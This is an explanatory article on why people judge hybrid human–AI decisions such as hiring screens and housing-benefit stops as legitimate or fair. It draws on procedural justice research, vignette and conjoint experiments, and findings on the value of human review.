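# What makes hybrid human and AI decisions feel legitimate to those affected by them

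## What is a hybrid decision, and what does it mean for one to feel legitimate?

A hybrid decision is a decision about a person to which both an AI system and a human contribute, in any proportion or order. Employers run job applications through software before a recruiter reads them, judges consult computed risk scores when they set bail, and public agencies use predictions to place refugees in towns or choose which benefit claims to check. Researchers call the person the decision is about (the applicant, the defendant, the claimant) the decision subject. A growing number of experiments test when decision subjects believe that an organisation had the right to decide about them in this way.

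In an invented example, a council pays a tenant housing benefit, which covers part of the rent. Software compares the tenant's file with other records and flags a probable overpayment, an official signs a letter, and the benefit stops. The tenant knows that the money has stopped and that the letter has someone's name on it. Small changes in how the council divides the work between the software and the official would create quite different arrangements.

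| Arrangement | What happens to the tenant's claim | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | An official reads the file and stops the benefit without any software | The official |
| Advisory control | Software flags the file or recommends a stop, and an official decides each case | The official |
| Supervisory control | Software stops the benefit, and an official monitors its decisions and may step in | The software, unless the official intervenes |
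| AI screening, then human choice | Software rejects some claims at renewal, and an official decides among those that pass | The software for the claims it rejects, the official for the rest |
| AI decision, human review on appeal | Software stops the benefit, and an official opens the file only if the tenant asks | The software, until the tenant appeals |
| AI alone | Software stops the benefit, and no official can override it | The software |

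To study hybrid decisions, researchers need to compare them with decisions made by a human alone or by AI alone. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier experiments by whether control was advisory or supervisory. In one supervisory experiment it describes, the human oversaw every decision, and in another, only those about which the software had low confidence.

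Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, offered American job seekers a system labelled "AI screens applicants first, human decides". An applicant whom the software rejects never reaches the human, even though the label sounds like it describes a human decision. Similarly, a tenant whose claim fails an AI screen is, for practical purposes, in the "AI alone" row.

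### Three things "control" can mean

Decision authority, recorded in the last column of the table, is the power to make the final decision. In the flagged-file case, the official holds it, at least formally.

The tenant may have process control, or voice, which is the power to present evidence and views before or after the decision. For example, the tenant might submit a payslip that proves the software used an old income figure. Voice is central to procedural justice theory, the psychology of why people care how a decision is made. The tenant may also have recourse, meaning anything a decision subject can use against an automated decision, such as an appeal, a human re-review or an opt-out. Decision control would let the tenant settle or veto the outcome, which no benefits office is likely to grant. None of these powers depends on who holds decision authority, since an office staffed entirely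 by humans can refuse all appeals and a fully automated one can accept evidence at every stage.

Hybrid decisions also differ in what the human reviewer does. An official might open the file, check the income, call the tenant and overrule the software. Another official with the same decision authority might sign two hundred letters in a morning. Effective oversight is human review by someone who has the authority, information, time and skill to correct wrong outputs, and who does correct them. Nominal oversight exists on paper or in a notice but seldom changes or improves a decision.

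Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, included this difference in an experiment with 1,598 American participants. In two of their four arrangements, an algorithm assisted a human who had the final say. One group read that the human would always carry out a separate analysis before deciding. Another read that the decision would usually rest on the algorithm alone, with the human analysing the material only in some cases. Few descriptions are this explicit. "AI suggests, human decides", the wording used by Wang and colleagues, doesn't specify how closely the human examines the case, and a real benefits letter is similarly vague. A tenant can therefore hold a false belief about human control even if everything the council wrote is true.

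### What it means to find a decision legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that the decision ought to be accepted. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) sets out two older definitions behind this one. The management scholar Mark Suchman considers an organisation legitimate when people see its actions as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by shared norms. The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy more narrowly, as people's feeling that they are obliged to comply with an authority whether or not they gain by it. The tenant might think it proper for a council to check claims with software and still feel no duty to repay the amount the software calculates. A survey on propriety and a survey on duty could therefore get different answers from the same tenant, though both would be published as findings on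 "legitimacy".

Suchman's definition of legitimacy fits hiring better because an employer, unlike a council, has no claim to an applicant's obedience. It still makes sense to ask whether an employer's use of algorithms is legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private organisations also hold algorithmic power over the public, and that this power needs to be recognised as justified authority.

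Perceived procedural justice is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, apart from its outcome. It is closely related to legitimacy but not the same. For example, a tenant may think the council's check of their rent was sloppy but still regard the council as the right body to do it. Or the tenant may accept that the check was careful but believe that the private contractor the council gave it to had no right to decide about anyone's rent.

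Trust is an expectation about how someone or something will behave. *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism* (Jackson and Oliveira, 2021) distinguishes it from legitimacy in the case of the police. Legitimacy is the public's belief that the police have the right to rule, while officers' trustworthiness is one of the criteria people use to judge whether the police use their power properly. On this account, trust is a reason for granting legitimacy. Trust also differs from use. A tenant may fill in the council's online form every month without trusting it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) likewise separates trust from observed reliance on an AI system.

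People may also be willing to take part in a process without seeing it as legitimate. Wang and colleagues asked their 1,919 job seekers whether an employer who uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, and whether they would apply to such an employer. On five-point scales, the average was 2.85 for the right to decide and 3.24 for the intention to apply. The two answers were fairly strongly correlated (0.65), yet 7.8% of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring and intended to apply anyway. Because people need jobs, the number of applications an employer receives doesn't measure consent. The number of claims a council receives is an even worse measure because, as Yurrita and colleagues point out, people have no alternative to dealing with public administration.

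Of the concepts related to legitimacy, satisfaction with the outcome is the hardest to separate from it. Martin and Waldman had respondents rate the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome for the person concerned lowered the rating by 43.9 points. A single slider cannot show whether people sincerely count good results among the things that make a decision rightful or call a decision legitimate because they like it.

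A cleaner test is to study only people who lost. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on policy questions in which all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some explored a display showing predicted support for a policy alongside personal experiences collected by an AI interviewer. Perceived legitimacy rose among these participants, which a favourable outcome cannot explain because nobody got one. Political scientists call this kind of acceptance losers' consent. However, the experiment concerned collective policy, and losing a policy argument is much less serious than losing money needed for rent.

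Much of the wider literature uses terms less precisely. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that authors often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. "Trust" and related words appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. A headline that people "accept" human review is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what respondents were asked.

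Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected could take part and be heard. Throughput legitimacy depends on the quality of the process between input and result, including its openness and accountability. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decisions achieve their intended results.

### Belief in authority and justified authority

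Everything so far concerns what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this the descriptive concept of legitimacy and traces its most influential form to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it. The normative concept concerns whether the authority is actually justified. The two can differ. Tenants might accept a scheme that no statute permits because the letters are courteous and signed, or reject one that is lawful and accurate. Experiments measure only the belief, and Martin and Waldman say explicitly that they do not aim to defend automated decisions.

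The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing in it is not enough. This distinction is especially relevant to hybrid decisions. Suppose the tenant accepts the letter because they think an official studied the file, when nobody did. The council's procedure then fails by the tenant's own standard, even though the tenant accepts the letter.

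### How researchers produce the evidence

Most findings about hybrid decisions come from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people different versions of a short case description and ask them to rate the case. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average ratings between large groups can be attributed to the wording. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach gave each participant one arrangement in three settings (policing, school admissions and refugee placement) and asked how fair the procedure was on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants did not learn how any particular case turned out, so satisfaction with the outcome could not affect their ratings.

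Martin and Waldman instead built their cases from a template. Each case began with a sentence about what a computer program decides, followed by a good or bad result for someone. Some surveys also included an extra factor behind the decision, such as race or the day of the week, and a safeguard, such as an appeal to a review board. The survey software chose these details at random. Each respondent rated 20 to 30 cases in about ten minutes, an average of no more than about 30 seconds per case.

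How people judge a decision-making arrangement depends on whether they see it alone or beside others. Yurrita and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagtegaal in which, for complex tasks, participants preferred a hybrid to a purely human decision-maker when they saw both side by side. That preference disappeared when each participant saw only one, as the tenant does.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features are randomised, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each, for a total of 30,704 system descriptions, and asked them to pick one system from each pair. The systems varied in six features: who decides, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, and whether the system offers an explanation, a human option from the start, human re-review after a rejection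 and an independent bias audit.

The arithmetic is simple. Respondents chose systems in which "AI decides alone" at a rate of 0.320, or 320 in every 1,000. They chose systems in which "AI suggests, human decides" at a rate of 0.604. Appeals, audits and error rates are spread by chance almost evenly over both groups of systems, so they roughly cancel out, and the difference is the average effect of putting a human in charge:

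0.604 − 0.320 = 0.284

That is about 28 percentage points. A regression that handles all six features at once gives 0.287.

This figure is an average effect, so it doesn't measure the share of people who prefer a human. For example, if AI alone raised the chance of choosing a system by 10 points for 60 people out of 100 and lowered it by 50 points for the other 40, the average effect would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14 points. AI alone would look unpopular even though most people leaned towards it, because the minority felt more strongly.

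In a field experiment, an organisation randomly varies how it handles real cases and records what the people affected do. The council could name the reviewing official in half of its letters, leave the name out of the rest, and count appeals, complaints and repayments. Such studies come closest to the behaviour that matters, but they are awkward to run. A council cannot, for example, randomly decide which tenants get a review that the law entitles them to.

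### Decision subjects and onlookers

A tenant whose benefit claim is being decided has rent at stake, unlike someone reading about the case in a study, and knows things that no vignette contains, such as why the income figure was wrong. Langer and Landers (2021), in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, therefore separate "second parties", the people a decision targets, from "third parties", who only observe it. Wang and colleagues cite that review when they say the two groups react differently, and they chose job seekers as respondents because they might really face the kind of system they were judging. Three quarters of them said an AI had evaluated them before. Yurrita and colleagues began their study of software that detects illegal holiday lets by interviewing 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers.

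Onlookers can also be wrong about what decision subjects feel. *Thumbs Up or Down*, a set of eleven studies of consumers, found that people reacted less positively to a favourable decision about themselves, such as an acceptance, when an algorithm rather than a human had made it. The gap was smaller for unfavourable decisions. Managers had predicted otherwise. The proposed explanation is that people more easily see a favourable decision as a reflection on themselves when a human makes it.

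Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found less of a divide. They asked participants whether they would want a procedure if it affected them personally and whether they would want it for the general public, and the preferences did not seem to differ. This is weak evidence that the distinction is unimportant, because the same people gave both answers, and they were only imagining being affected, with nothing at stake in the result.

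Stated choices also differ from behaviour even when researchers recruit the right people. Langer and Landers warn that findings may generalise poorly because the field relies so heavily on particular methods, such as vignette studies. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, respondents had to choose one of two systems and could not refuse both. The safeguards also required no money or effort from them, whereas an appeal like the tenant's may take weeks, with rent due in the meantime.

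## Why do people care how a decision is reached?

People who lose money or a job care about the loss, but they also care how the decision was made, often more than officials expect. In the 1980s, New Jersey's courts tried to clear a backlog of civil trials by sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, an informal hearing whose result either side could reject. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that the number of trials barely changed, since few of these cases had ever gone to trial. But private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and cases took longer to finish. Many litigants were passing up a settlement to get a hearing. In surveys, the reason they gave most often was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning or keeping costs down.

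Psychologists have two explanations for why people want a say in decisions that affect them. On the control account, they want it because it protects their interests. On the relational account, they want it because being listened to shows that the authority thinks they count. Either would explain why a tenant whose housing benefit has stopped wants somebody at the council to look at their payslip. The accounts differ on whether the tenant would still want this if the payslip could not change anything.

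### The control account

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded the field with their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). They divided the handling of a dispute into a process stage, in which the parties present evidence and arguments, and a decision stage. Procedures differ in how they distribute control over these stages, called process control and decision control. Parties who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but can still refuse the outcome. In an adversarial trial they hand the decision to a judge but run their own side of the case. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, an official both gathers the evidence and decides.

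Thibaut and Walker described imaginary conflicts to American students and asked which procedure was fairest. They left out words like "judge" and "lawyer" that might remind the students of real courts. MacCoun reports that a strong majority chose the adversarial procedure. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose own courts are inquisitorial, though people in Asian countries tended to divide their support between the adversarial model and mediation. In *Justice at the Millennium*, Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) summarise the result by saying that people are willing to give up control over the decision as long as they keep control over the process.

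Thibaut and Walker argued that people want fair procedures because fair procedures produce fair outcomes. In their view, deciding your own case is the surest way to protect your interests, and presenting the evidence is the next best. The tenant can't decide the claim, but can at least make sure that the person who does has seen the right payslip.

A benefits office is closer to the inquisitorial arrangement than to a trial, because the council collects the records and then rules on them, as councils did long before they used software. In *Procedure*, an early work from Thibaut and Walker's group, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues discuss how governments allocate benefits and argue that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. In 1978 Thibaut and Walker added that inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about the truth, while adversarial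 ones suit conflicts of interest. By that rule, the council could investigate the tenant's income on its own but should give the tenant a stronger say over how quickly to repay. MacCoun finds this division hard to sustain in practice. Even the tenant's income is not purely a matter of fact if someone has to decide whether a one-off bonus counts towards it.

Actual litigants also seem ready to let others decide. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their civil cases reached court. They judged procedures mainly by who had control and preferred that a third party have it, particularly if an attorney spoke on their behalf. They least liked procedures in which they would speak freely with the other side. People can apparently want a voice without wanting to do the talking themselves, so a tenant might be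 content for a welfare adviser to speak for them.

### The relational account

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) and extended it to authorities in general in a 1992 chapter. People rely on groups for things they could not get alone, but relying on a group also exposes them to neglect and exploitation. They therefore pay close attention to how its authorities treat them, and use this as evidence of where they stand. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, set out the three judgements that matter most:

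- trust in benevolence, the belief that the authority considers one's needs and tries to be fair
- status recognition, the feeling that the authority has shown the dignity and respect due to a full member of the group
- neutrality, the belief that the decision rests on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts

On this account, a council that asks the tenant for an explanation before stopping the money treats the tenant as someone worth listening to. That has value even if the official then rejects the explanation.

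Trust and neutrality don't separate the two accounts very well, because an official who is neutral and means well is also more likely to get the income right. In *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice*, Salvadorans evaluated their government and a procedure for seeking redress after a rights violation. Trust, neutrality and standing affected their fairness judgements partly through concerns about outcomes. Respect separates the accounts better. A polite letter doesn't correct an income figure, so if politeness makes the procedure seem fairer, that effect is hard to explain with the control account.

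The relational account also implies that procedure should matter more to people who feel they belong. MacCoun reviews several studies that support this. Fair treatment has a stronger effect when the authority comes from a person's own group, and a weaker one on people who identify strongly with a minority group but only weakly with the wider society. A tenant who feels no tie to the council may therefore care about little besides the rent money. Beliefs about hierarchy also matter. In the four studies of *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, people who were less accepting of large power differences put more weight on how authorities treated them, while those who were more accepting focused on whether the outcome was favourable.

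Lind and Tyler wrote about human authorities. A program cannot respect the tenant or look down on them, but the council chose to use the program, and the tenant may infer from that choice how much of an official's time the council thought their claim deserved.

### Voice that cannot change the result

To tell the accounts apart, researchers need a situation in which people have a voice but gain nothing by it. Robert Folger, the psychologist who named the voice effect, came close to this in 1977. His experiment varied both whether people had a voice and whether their outcomes improved. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, voice reduced felt injustice even when it did not improve the outcome. This result counts against the control account but does not rule it out, because people whose opinion achieved nothing this time may still have hoped that it would count next time.

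Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley controlled for that hope in 1990 by varying when people could speak. The experimenter set students a performance goal for a task they were about to do. Some students could give their opinion on the goal before it was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards could not affect the goal, yet they rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did. Those who spoke beforehand gave the highest ratings.

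The order of the three groups supports both accounts. Neither the people who spoke too late nor those who did not speak at all had any influence over the decision, so influence cannot explain the gap between them. The further gap between speaking in time and speaking too late is roughly what the chance of influence adds. However, a work goal in a laboratory matters much less than a rent payment, and influence would probably matter more when the stakes are higher.

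Real appeals usually mix the two kinds of value. If the tenant appeals after the benefit has stopped, they speak after the decision, like the late speakers in the experiment, but they may still get it reversed. A tenant who says that an appeal made the process fairer could mean that it gave them a chance to get the money back, or that somebody finally listened.

Lind and colleagues later tested whether the relational judgements could account for the whole voice effect. They asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute and rate how much voice they had, how fair the process was, and how benevolent, respectful and neutral the other party was. Those last three judgements appeared to explain the link between voice and fairness, both in this study and in a second one with American and Japanese students. If voice worked in some other way, it should have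 stayed clearly correlated with fairness once the analysis allowed for them. The second study also included procedures in which a third party resolves the dispute, and trust in benevolence was more closely correlated with fairness in these than in disputes between two people. That makes sense if people worry more about good intentions when somebody has power over them, as the council has over the tenant.

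This is weaker evidence than the 1990 experiment because the students gave all their ratings at once, and someone who remembers a dispute fondly will probably rate everything about it highly. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice (2003)* used random assignment again, in two studies where people appraised their own written assignment after the researchers promised them one of three levels of influence over the evaluation. People who appreciated the chance to express their views judged the evaluation more just. But the researchers randomly assigned only the level of influence, so the link between appreciation and perceived justice is also a correlation.

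Other findings support the control account. MacCoun describes two experiments by Kees van den Bos and Jan-Willem van Prooijen in which the lack of a voice felt most unjust when people could easily see that the outcome could have been different. A tenant who is £5 over the income limit has more reason to resent an unread payslip than one who is £5,000 over. MacCoun concludes that the voice effect is remarkably robust, while Thibaut and Walker's explanation of it has "fared less well". That seems right about the strict version of their explanation, in which only influence matters, but influence still played a substantial part in the 1990 experiment.

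Sometimes neither a voice nor respect helps much. When Linda Skitka and David Houston gave people independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, those people considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Benefit claimants are often in a similar position. The tenant knows what their wages were, so if the council's figure is wrong, a courteous hearing that ends with the same figure is unlikely to feel fair.

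### Six rules for a fair procedure

People might look for more than voice. In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, Leventhal (1980) examined how groups of every size allocate rewards, punishments and resources, which is closer to the work of a benefits office than a trial is. He proposed six rules that a procedure should follow for people to see it as fair. The table applies them to the tenant's case.

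| Rule | What it means for the tenant | How software might help | How software might do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Tenants with the same income get the same decision, this month and next | It applies one calculation to every file | An update may change the result for an identical claim |
| Bias suppression | Nobody with a prejudice or a stake in the result decides | It has no grudge against the tenant | It may repeat prejudices in old records, or serve a contractor who earns more from each overpayment found |
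| Accuracy | The council uses the right income and rent figures | It can compare more records than an official has time for | It may match the wrong person or an old wage, and do so in thousands of files |
| Correctability | The tenant can get a mistake put right | Staff can search for every file with the same fault | Staff may be unable to explain a flag or override it |
| Representativeness | The council takes account of the views of tenants and others affected | It may free up staff time for interviews | It may decide before anyone has asked the tenant anything |
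| Ethicality | The procedure fits ordinary moral standards | It may reduce intrusive home visits | It may search private data, or stop rent money without anyone considering hardship |

Software is most likely to do well on consistency, and on accuracy too if the records are good. It most threatens correctability and representativeness, because both require the council to consider information that was not in its records. It could either suppress bias or add to it.

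An official in charge of each case can listen to the tenant and correct the income figure, but two officials may treat the same flag differently, and one of them may dislike the tenant. Advisory control therefore improves representativeness and correctability but makes decisions somewhat less consistent. Whether decision subjects find that trade-off worthwhile depends on how much each rule matters to them, which Leventhal's list alone doesn't show.

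What the tenant can see probably matters too. The tenant sees only one decision, and can't judge consistency or error rates from that. But the tenant can tell from a single letter whether anyone asked for the payslip and whether there is a number to call. Software may therefore improve a council's procedure in ways no individual tenant notices, while making it visibly worse for every tenant.

People judging a procedure from the outside may have different priorities from those it affects. In *Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation*, about 80 members of the UK public ranked six characteristics of a fair procedure. Accuracy came first, followed by consistency, impartiality, reversibility, transparency and, last, voice. An automated system could arguably do well on the top three. However, these respondents were judging how a health service should allocate resources, and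 none was waiting for a decision on their own case.

### Four kinds of justice

Researchers who study fairness at work now usually distinguish four kinds of justice, and the tenant could have a complaint about any of them. Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, here the loss of the benefit. Procedural justice is the fairness of how the council reached that outcome. Interpersonal justice is about whether the council treats the tenant with politeness, dignity and respect, including whether its letter accuses them of fraud. Informational justice is about whether the council explains honestly and adequately what it did and why.

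Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* traces how researchers came to distinguish four kinds of fairness. They began with outcomes (distributive justice), added procedures in 1975 and personal treatment in 1986, and later split treatment into respect and information. Separate measures of the four fit survey responses better than a single measure does, but people who rate one highly tend to rate the others highly too. Correlations are typically above 0.5 between distributive and procedural justice, and above 0.6 between procedural and informational justice. A tenant who is angry about the money may well give the letter and the phone call low ratings too.

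The labels also make experiments harder to compare. Tyler counts respectful treatment as part of procedural justice, whereas Colquitt's scales measure it separately. Two experiments may both report that a human reviewer improved "procedural justice", even though people in one thought the reviewer would be more accurate and people in the other thought the reviewer would be kinder.

### From fair procedure to obedience

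Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) extended the argument from single decisions to the law as a whole. When authorities treat people fairly, people come to see them as legitimate and feel that they ought to obey them, so they comply even when punishment is unlikely. If this is right, a tenant whose claim the council handles fairly should be more willing to repay an overpayment without being threatened, and to report a pay rise honestly next year.

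Tyler interviewed the same Chicago residents twice. The opinion they gave in the first interview of how fairly the police and courts behaved predicted their later compliance with the law better than their earlier compliance predicted their later opinion. This is some evidence that the opinion comes before the compliance.

Lind and three other researchers also found evidence in people's behaviour. They pooled data on people whose civil cases had gone to non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine US states. These litigants could accept the award or demand a trial. Their choice was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). Standardised coefficients put different factors on a common scale, where zero means no relationship.

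People can obey a decision without accepting it, though. In Tyler and Yuen Huo's survey of Californians about their encounters with legal authorities, trust in the authority's motives predicted acceptance of the outcome with a coefficient of 0.46, fair treatment with 0.32, and the fairness of the outcome with 0.09. For compliance, the coefficients were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo attribute the drop to authorities' power to compel people to comply. A council has much the same power when it can deduct an overpayment from future benefit.

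The political scientist James Gibson questioned the direction of the link between fairness and legitimacy. Perhaps people who already regard an institution as legitimate give it the benefit of the doubt about its procedures. In a 1987 survey he found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that Tyler's theory predicts this pattern. If fairness affects acceptance only by way of legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be about

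0.42 × 0.15 = 0.063

which is close to what Gibson found. But the calculation gives the same answer if legitimacy comes first and produces both the perception of fairness and the acceptance. The numbers fit either story. MacCoun thinks that causation almost surely runs in both directions.

The most persistent critics are the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, who debated Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13, 2017). They accept that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate mostly report obeying the law. But they argued that nobody had established that a policy which makes officers behave more fairly would change either perceived legitimacy or compliance. Tyler replied that large literatures in social psychology and management, including experiments, make it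 plausible that the theory works for policing, and that reform need not wait. In their response, Nagin and Telep noted that Tyler agreed that direct evidence from policing was scarce, and the remaining disagreement was mainly over how plainly to tell policymakers this.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, revisit the question with newer studies. They find encouraging signs that training can change officers' attitudes and that some forms of community policing improve citizens' views of the police. But they still find no convincing evidence that fair treatment increases compliance by making the police seem more legitimate. They argue that the problem goes beyond a lack of randomised trials, because people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, community and history, and one or two polite encounters may not change them. They still think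 fair treatment is worth having for its own sake.

This criticism also applies to hybrid decisions. A tenant who has dealt with the council for twenty years already has a view of it, and a line about human review in a letter may hardly change that view. Someone who reads about an unnamed council in a vignette experiment has no such history, so the same line could affect them much more. Such experiments may therefore overstate how much an actual council would gain from having a human reviewer.

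### What each account predicts when the AI makes mistakes

The control and relational accounts lead to different predictions about hybrid decisions, which an experimenter can test by varying how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose software flags 1,000 housing benefit claims, and an official who reviews them catches half of the wrong flags. If 10% of the flags are wrong, the official saves 50 tenants from losing money they are owed. If 30% are wrong, the official saves 150, and if none are wrong, the official saves nobody. People who value the official only for correcting errors should therefore want a review much more when the software is bad and not care about having one when it is perfect, whereas people who value the respect that personal attention conveys should want one equally in all three cases.

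A simple formula covers both accounts and the mixtures between them:

value of a human = standing + (correction × error rate)

In the pure correction account, people care how a decision is reached only because a good process corrects errors, while in the pure relational account they care only because the process recognizes their standing. Both reasons may well matter. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted to be able to understand an AI system's decisions at every accuracy level tested, but rated this as less important the more accurate the system was. Wang and colleagues tested whether error rates similarly affect how much job seekers value human involvement and recourse, and found that the preference for a human did not grow as the share of wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

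Neither result would be as decisive as the formula suggests. A preference for humans that grows with the error rate would not prove that people want correction, because a worse system also leaves more people with bad outcomes. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue in *An integrative framework* that the effect of a fair procedure depends on how favourable the outcome is. Procedure tends to matter most to people who have lost. In a real benefits office, demand for human review could therefore rise with the errors because more people had lost, even if all of them wanted respect rather than correction. An experiment avoids this problem if it only states an error rate and never tells people how their own case turned out.

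A preference that stays flat is also ambiguous. People may doubt that a human would catch the extra errors, or they may like having some control. The doubt is reasonable when an official signs two hundred letters in a morning. As for control, an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

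People can also have a selfish reason to want a human even when the AI is perfectly accurate. The tenant may know that the software is right about the overpayment and still ask for an official, because an official might agree to spread the repayments over two years.

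## Does adding a human make an AI decision feel fairer, and does the human's role matter?

Most early experiments on how people judge algorithms left out hybrid decisions. Researchers had one group read about a decision by a person and another read about the same decision by software, then compared their ratings. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) covers 39 studies of this and related questions, with more than 25,000 observations in total. Eleven concerned criminal justice, seven work, and 23 came from the United States. Their results are hard to combine because the researchers meant different things by fairness. Some asked about outcomes and others about the process, and some computer scientists defined a fair process only by which personal details the software used.

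The evidence is now clearer for decisions at work. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. On average, people rated algorithmic decisions lower than human ones for justice, fairness and trust, and found organisations that used algorithms less attractive. How negative their reactions were depended partly on how much of the decision the software took over. But personnel decisions often call for social judgement, so this average may not apply to a council that checks income figures.

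### When people prefer the AI

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise several studies in which people favoured AI over human decision-makers. In one, students rated an algorithm's university admissions decisions as fairer and less biased than a human committee's. In a study by Araujo and colleagues, people rated humans and algorithms about equally overall, but considered the algorithm fairer when the consequences were severe, as in a decision to bring criminal charges. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants who saw a picture suggesting that a city had few Black police officers preferred red-light cameras to traffic control by an officer.

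The last result suggests that people compare the AI with the particular humans it would replace. If they expect those humans to be prejudiced, software looks better to them, even if they would normally want a person to decide. A tenant who thinks the local housing officer dislikes them might also prefer software.

The kind of task matters too. In *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions on public employees' procedural justice*, Nagtegaal (2021) ran two survey experiments on managers' decisions about staff, with 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees. Using an algorithm raised perceived procedural justice for simple decisions, but for complex ones employees thought it fairer to involve a manager than to leave the decision to a computer. Chaire administration numérique's French-language summary of the study, *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*,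 gives an employee's daily allowance as an example of a simple decision and a performance review as a complex one. The employees considered managers subjective and algorithms objective. Objectivity helps with an allowance, but for a performance review they wanted someone with emotional intelligence.

By that standard, a housing benefit claim could be simple or complex. Adding up twelve payslips is like setting an allowance, but deciding whether a tenant had a good excuse for reporting a pay rise late is more like a performance review.

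### How much the outcome matters

People also judge a process by what they got out of it. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers receive a "Master" qualification, which gives them access to better-paid tasks. The researchers described a new algorithm for awarding it, asked workers for their ID so that the algorithm could check their record, and then showed each worker a pass or a fail. The results were random, as the researchers explained afterwards.

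Among the 579 workers in the analysis, those who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Workers who failed gave lower ratings whether they had expected to pass or fail. Some workers also saw a table showing that the algorithm made far more mistakes for some groups than others, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. This evidence of bias lowered their ratings by about 0.4 points, less than half the effect of failing.

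In an online experiment with 929 people, the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer similarly found that a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people considered an AI fair, trusted it and accepted it. The experiment covered four situations where an AI allocated resources.

### Four procedures in three settings

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach avoided this problem because their participants never learned how any case turned out. About 400 people rated each of the four procedures. In two, an algorithm assisted an official, who analysed either every case (high involvement) or only some (low involvement). In the third, an official decided without software, and in the fourth, an algorithm made a decision that no human could override. The table gives the average fairness ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

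| Setting | Human alone | High human involvement | Low human involvement | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Overall, high involvement scored significantly higher than all the other procedures, and the machine alone scored significantly lower. Low involvement and human alone did not differ significantly. Every average was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole participants did not consider even the fully automated procedure unfair.

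The differences are modest. The largest is 0.56 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.55. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the high-involvement group would rate their procedure higher than a random person from the machine group rated theirs about 60% of the time.

A council could add an official to an automated system, or it could give software to officials who now work alone. In this experiment, moving from the machine alone to high human involvement added a fairly steady 0.52 to 0.59 points across settings. Moving from a human alone to high human involvement added 0.51 points in policing, 0.29 in refugee placement and only 0.14 in school admissions, where the difference could be chance. The benefit of adding software therefore depended on how people saw the humans already in charge.

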